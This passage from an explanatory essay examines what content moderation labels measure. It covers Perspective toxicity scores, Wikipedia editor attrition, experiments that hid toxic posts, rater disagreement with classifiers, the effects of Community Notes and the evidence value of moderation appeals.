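Pain scores are human ratings too, and two people with the same pain may choose different numbers. But the outcome of interest here is the patient's experience, which only the patient can observe. It is less clear how doctors should use the model's score. They use severity to help decide who gets a new knee, so a measure that reflects more of Black patients' pain could lead to more of them being offered surgery. Pierson and colleagues could not say exactly what the model was responding to in the X-rays, and they did not test whether surgery relieves pain in patients whose knees the model rates as severe but radiologists rate as mild.

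## Content moderation labels and the harm they stand for

Social media platforms rarely learn whether a post hurt anyone. Most moderation labels record only raters' impressions of a post, but one widely used label also includes a prediction that researchers can check.

The label comes from Perspective, a free tool that Google and Jigsaw, its online safety unit, launched to score comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, a comment's score reflects how closely it resembles comments that people had called toxic or likely to drive someone away.

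Perspective API will end on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a loss for research because many researchers had come to use Perspective as a measuring instrument.

### What the raters predicted

Jigsaw slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser, show that raters for a public dataset of about two million comments were asked whether a comment was likely to make "you" leave a discussion. The published definition refers to "someone" instead, which is a different forecast. If a comment would drive away one reader in ten, a well-informed rater should predict that it will make someone leave a busy discussion, but only one rater in ten should predict that they would leave.

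The question also combines the forecast with a judgment about tone, so a rater can say yes because a comment is rude, without considering whether anybody would leave. The training data contain no record of who left, so a classifier can only learn to predict what raters will say. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 means only that about eight in ten raters would call the comment toxic, not that a reader has an 80 percent chance of leaving.

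### Wikipedia editors after a toxic comment

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, studied what editors did after receiving toxic comments. They collected all 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. A comment counted as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.8 or more for toxicity or any of five related qualities, such as insult or threat. The labels came from a classifier trained on human ratings, not from people who had read these comments.

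Smirnov and colleagues counted the days on which each editor was active, meaning they made at least one edit, in the 100 days before and after receiving a toxic comment. They then subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment. The toxic comment was associated with an extra loss of 1.2 active days on English Wikipedia. Estimates for the other languages ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French, but the researchers warn against comparing languages, because the same toxicity score may not mean the same thing in each.

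The effect on newcomers is larger than the average of one lost day suggests. On English Wikipedia, 47 percent of editors stop after their first edit. Across the study, people who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If that ratio held for first edits on English Wikipedia, about 71 percent of those who received a toxic comment would stop.

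A toxicity label would be quite informative about whether newcomers who received a toxic comment will leave, but not about newcomers in general. If one in a hundred newcomers receives a toxic comment, knowing which ones did provides only about 0.002 bits per newcomer about who will leave. Most newcomers who leave never received one.

Higher scores went with greater losses, which suggests that the score contains some information about how much a comment hurts. It is harder to show that the comments caused people to leave, because an editor in a bitter dispute might attract insults and also grow tired of Wikipedia. The preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but the published title claims only an association. The researchers cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia users that gives some support for a causal effect. Among those who had witnessed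 harassment, 20 percent said they had stopped contributing for a while and 5 percent that they had stopped altogether. The survey was voluntary and would have missed many people who had already left.

The study's outcome also differs from the one in Perspective's definition. An editor who abandoned an argument on a talk page but continued to edit articles would not count as a loss in this study. It measured a more serious consequence, and only for the person who received the comment, not other readers.

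### Hiding toxic content

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found that people spent less time on social media when toxic comments were hidden. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For six weeks in 2022, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group and hid nothing for the rest.

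The labels again came from a classifier trained on human ratings, this time the open-source Detoxify. The extension hid anything with a score above 0.3, which corresponds to roughly three in ten raters calling it toxic. This removed 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies that the treated group would have seen.

People in that group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2 percent. An index of engagement across the three platforms, which included time, posts, reactions and ad clicks, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that one would expect engagement to rise, given the raters' definition of toxicity.

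The results don't contradict the Wikipedia study, because the two measured different things:

| | Wikipedia comments | Browser experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour | Editors who received a comment | People browsing social media |
| What happened | A toxic comment arrived | Toxic content disappeared |
| Lowest score treated as toxic | 0.8 | Just above 0.3 |
| Outcome | Days with an edit, and leaving Wikipedia | Time, clicks and other activity |
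| Random assignment | No | Yes |

An insult gives its target a reason to leave, but people who see strangers insulting each other may stay to watch. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so.

More clicking doesn't mean people were better off. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts in future. They found some evidence that people asked for more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but no clear difference for a post that only contained swearing. A platform that measured harm by lost time would treat both kinds of post as beneficial, even if people disliked the hateful one.

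Time on one platform can also fall because people go elsewhere. The treated group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their posts and comments became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter, so hiding toxic content may have benefited people outside the experiment. The same classifier scored these posts, so this result isn't an independent check on the label.

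Experiments that change the whole feed are harder to interpret. Kalra (2025) replaced personalised recommendations with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent and use of the platform by 35 percent, but people also lost the recommendations they liked, so toxicity can't explain the whole drop in use. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky experiment in which people saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform. Enjoyment and time spent are separate outcomes, so a redesign could preserve one while reducing the other.

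### How well people foresee an attack

Moderators sometimes have to judge where a conversation is going before anyone has broken a rule. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) used 1,270 pairs of conversations between Wikipedia editors to test whether people can do this. Both conversations in a pair began politely on the same talk page, but only one ended in a personal attack. In one pair, about an article on hikers who died mysteriously, the conversation that ended in an attack opened with a blunt demand to know why something was missing, while the other opened with a tentative question about whether a newspaper was reliable.

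For 100 of the pairs, volunteers read the first comment and reply from each conversation and guessed which conversation would turn hostile. The majority of three volunteers was right 72 percent of the time, or 0.14 bits per pair. Across all the pairs, choosing by Perspective's scores for the first comment and reply was right 60.5 percent of the time, or about 0.03 bits per pair. A model that combined those scores with signs of politeness and the type of opening remark was right 64.9 percent of the time. With only 100 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the volunteers runs from about 63 to 80 percent, so their advantage over the best model is uncertain.

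The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Perspective, because Zhang and colleagues had used it to select candidate conversations whose opening comments all scored below 0.4. This restriction of range removed most of the differences the scores could have detected.

The researchers used Perspective to find conversations that might contain a personal attack, then kept those that three crowd workers unanimously said ended in one. The 72 percent figure therefore measures how well one group of people predicted what another group would call an attack, in cases clear enough that all three workers agreed.

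Moderators usually have to judge a conversation while it is still going, without a second one to compare it with. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read debates from Change My View, a Reddit forum, one comment at a time. After each comment, they could raise an alert or read on, and an alert was a success if it came before a personal attack. Half of the conversations ended in an attack, according to the forum's moderators, who had marked a comment in each as rude or hostile.

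| | Attacks foreseen (percent) | False alarms (percent) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 48.9 | 24.4 | 0.05 |
| Second round | 55.6 | 15.6 | 0.13 |

The volunteers learned after each conversation whether they had been right, which may be why they improved. False alarms fell from 11 to 7, a small change in absolute terms because each round included only 45 conversations that stayed civil. On the same conversations, the best available model raised false alarms 36.2 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that people were better at waiting when a tense exchange was about to calm down.

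Even if they performed as well as in the second round, the volunteers would raise many false alarms on an ordinary forum, where attacks are less common. If 5 percent of conversations ended in an attack, only about one alert in six would be correct. One advantage of the experiment is that nobody acted on the alerts, so they couldn't change how a conversation ended.

### Classifiers and the people they overrule

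Most evaluations of toxicity classifiers compare the classifier's output with the majority vote of several raters and don't follow what happens afterwards. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead compared classifiers' output with each rater's label.

Some disagreement comes from lapses, so they first estimated how often raters depart from their own usual answer. If this happens with probability p each time, and the lapses are independent, a rater who labels a comment twice will give two different answers with probability

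$$r=2p(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Jigsaw's dataset included about 100,000 repeated labels. On one group of heavily disputed comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so p was about 0.18. Suppose six of ten raters call such a comment toxic. Lapses pull the observed split towards even, and the correction is

$$\frac{0.6-p}{1-2p}\approx 0.65$$

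About 65 percent of raters would then usually call the comment toxic, and the other 35 percent usually would not. The correction removes some of the disagreement, but most of it remains.

The researchers then measured the AUC of classifiers against these corrected individual labels instead of the majority labels. The score of a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority fell from 1.0 to 0.73. A trained classifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73, so it was already close to the best that any imitation of the majority could achieve. On a task with little real disagreement, deciding which meaning of a word a sentence used, the classifier that always matched the majority still matched 99.7 percent of individual labels.

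The perfect toxicity classifier also detected only 49 percent of individual "toxic" labels, which means that the majority disagreed about half of the times that a person would consistently call a comment toxic. If raters answered whether they themselves would leave, many of those outvoted labels could be correct, because each label is a forecast about a different person and a majority vote replaces them all with one label.

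The exact figures depend on the correction for lapses. Another way of estimating p gave the perfect classifier an AUC of 0.81. In a test on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, the correction closed only about a third of the gap between the uncorrected AUC and the AUC based on people's usual answers. The true ceiling may therefore be higher than 0.73, though still well below 1.

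These scores show how many raters would disagree with a classifier, but they don't measure harm, such as which raters would have left the discussion. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Young adults and LGBTQ+ people, who have historically faced more harassment, were also more likely to do so. People in these groups may notice harm that others miss, or they may react more strongly to the same words. To tell which, a developer would need to track what each person did afterwards. Either explanation could matter to a platform that wants people to stay.

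### Three ways to judge Community Notes

Misinformation labels have a different target, since a post can be false without being offensive. On X, formerly Twitter, users can write and rate Community Notes, which add context to posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Researchers could judge this system by whether it agrees with professional fact-checkers, whether the notes are accurate, or whether they reduce the spread of false posts, but a system that does well on one of these measures may do poorly on the others.

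*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory experiments in which groups of as few as 15 ordinary people identified misinformation as accurately as professionals. If fact-checkers supplied the answers treated as correct, the experiments measured whether ordinary people agree with professionals, and both groups could make the same mistakes. People who choose to write notes may also differ from those researchers recruit.

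Data from X suggest that the share of "true" verdicts depends heavily on which posts people choose to check. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Grok judged 51.4 percent of them true, while Community Notes writers marked the post as not misleading in 27.3 percent of their notes on those posts. Only 8 percent of professional fact-checkers' verdicts were "true". These percentages don't measure agreement, since two judges could each call half of all claims true and disagree about every one. Fact-checkers and note writers choose what to check and tend to pick claims that look false, whereas Grok answers whatever users ask.

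Readers almost never see a note saying that a post is true. About a fifth of the 3.1 million notes in X's public data support the post they are attached to, but only two of those have kept the "helpful" status that a note needs for display, compared with 267,538 notes that flag a problem. A post without a displayed note could be true, or false but unnoticed, or the subject of a note that raters couldn't agree on.

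High ratings don't guarantee that a note is accurate. A note approved by people with opposing views is less likely to be merely partisan, but both sides can believe the same mistake. Users also rate notes for helpfulness, and they might find a clearly written note with a wrong date more helpful than a correct but confusing one. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to check the claims in a sample of notes without knowing how users had rated them. The sample would need to include notes that X didn't display, so that researchers could tell whether the ratings favoured accurate ones.

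The evidence on spread is better. Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which users had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers combined several posts without a displayed note into a comparison that had spread in almost the same way until the note appeared. They then compared how the two spread over the next 48 hours.

| | Change after the note appeared (percent) | Change over the post's life (percent) |
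|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1 | −11.6 |
| Likes | −44.1 | −13.3 |
| Replies | −21.9 | −6.9 |
| Views | −13.5 | −5.5 |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. The repost figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note came before the note appeared. A faster system could therefore prevent more reposts even if its notes were no more persuasive.

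As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as expected, since the note wasn't there yet. The comparison could still be wrong if something else happened around the same time, such as a news report that debunked the post and also persuaded people to approve the note.

Other studies disagree on whether notes reduce spread. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study that found an average reduction of 61 percent and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A 2025 review, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, considers the evidence on effectiveness insufficient. It also reports that notes lead to angrier replies and sometimes draw attention to the posts they criticise. *Community Fact-Checks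 Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that authors do not lose followers after receiving a note.

A fall in reposts doesn't show that a note was right, because a persuasive but mistaken note could also make people stop sharing a post. The harm would then come from the note. Fewer reposts are also only a rough guide to how many people avoided a false belief, since someone can believe a post without sharing it. Experiments that ask people what they believe measure this more directly. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, people were better at recognising misleading posts when they saw notes beside them.

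### Why a successful appeal is another judgment

None of these studies shows whether the posts that platform moderators remove would have done more harm than the posts they leave up. The Wikipedia and browser studies used classifiers trained on crowd raters' labels, and the study of Reddit debates used moderators' marks as the outcome. Removal also makes this harm hard to measure, because nobody can observe how people would have reacted to a post they never saw.

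Platforms have records of appeals, but a reversal is a second label, so it doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. In a study cited by Gordon and colleagues, moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other about 29 percent of removed posts. If a second moderator took a fresh look at each appeal, disagreement alone could reverse a similar share of removals, even if the post's author had provided no new information.

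Suppose the two moderators are each right 84 percent of the time, on both harmful and harmless posts, and their errors are independent. If one removes a post and the other restores it, the chance that the post was harmful returns to the base rate, so the reversal gives no reason to prefer the second verdict.

A reversal on appeal is better evidence that the first label was wrong when the second reviewer knows more than the first did. The post's author might have explained that a slur came from a quotation, or the second reviewer might be a specialist who recognises a phrase that the first moderator misunderstood. Even then, the appeal usually settles only whether the post broke a rule, which is a poor guide to harm. A nude photo can break a rule without hurting anyone, and newcomers can be driven away by posts that the rules allow.

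Appeals are also a selected sample. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and reviewers restore 30 posts. The reversal rate is 30 percent of appeals but 3 percent of removals, and the appeals don't show whether the other 900 removals were correct. Some users who didn't appeal may have accepted that they broke a rule, while others may have given up or left the platform. Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful posts that moderators left up.

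Restored posts could provide some outcome data, because people can see them again. A platform could check whether the people mentioned in them become less active. But a reviewer considered these posts acceptable, so they can't show what effect the posts that stayed down would have had. A more direct test would take borderline posts, hide each one from a random half of the people likely to see it, and compare how the two halves behave and what they say about their experience. The browser experiment shows that selective hiding is practical. The test would not be acceptable for credible threats, because leaving them visible could put someone in danger.
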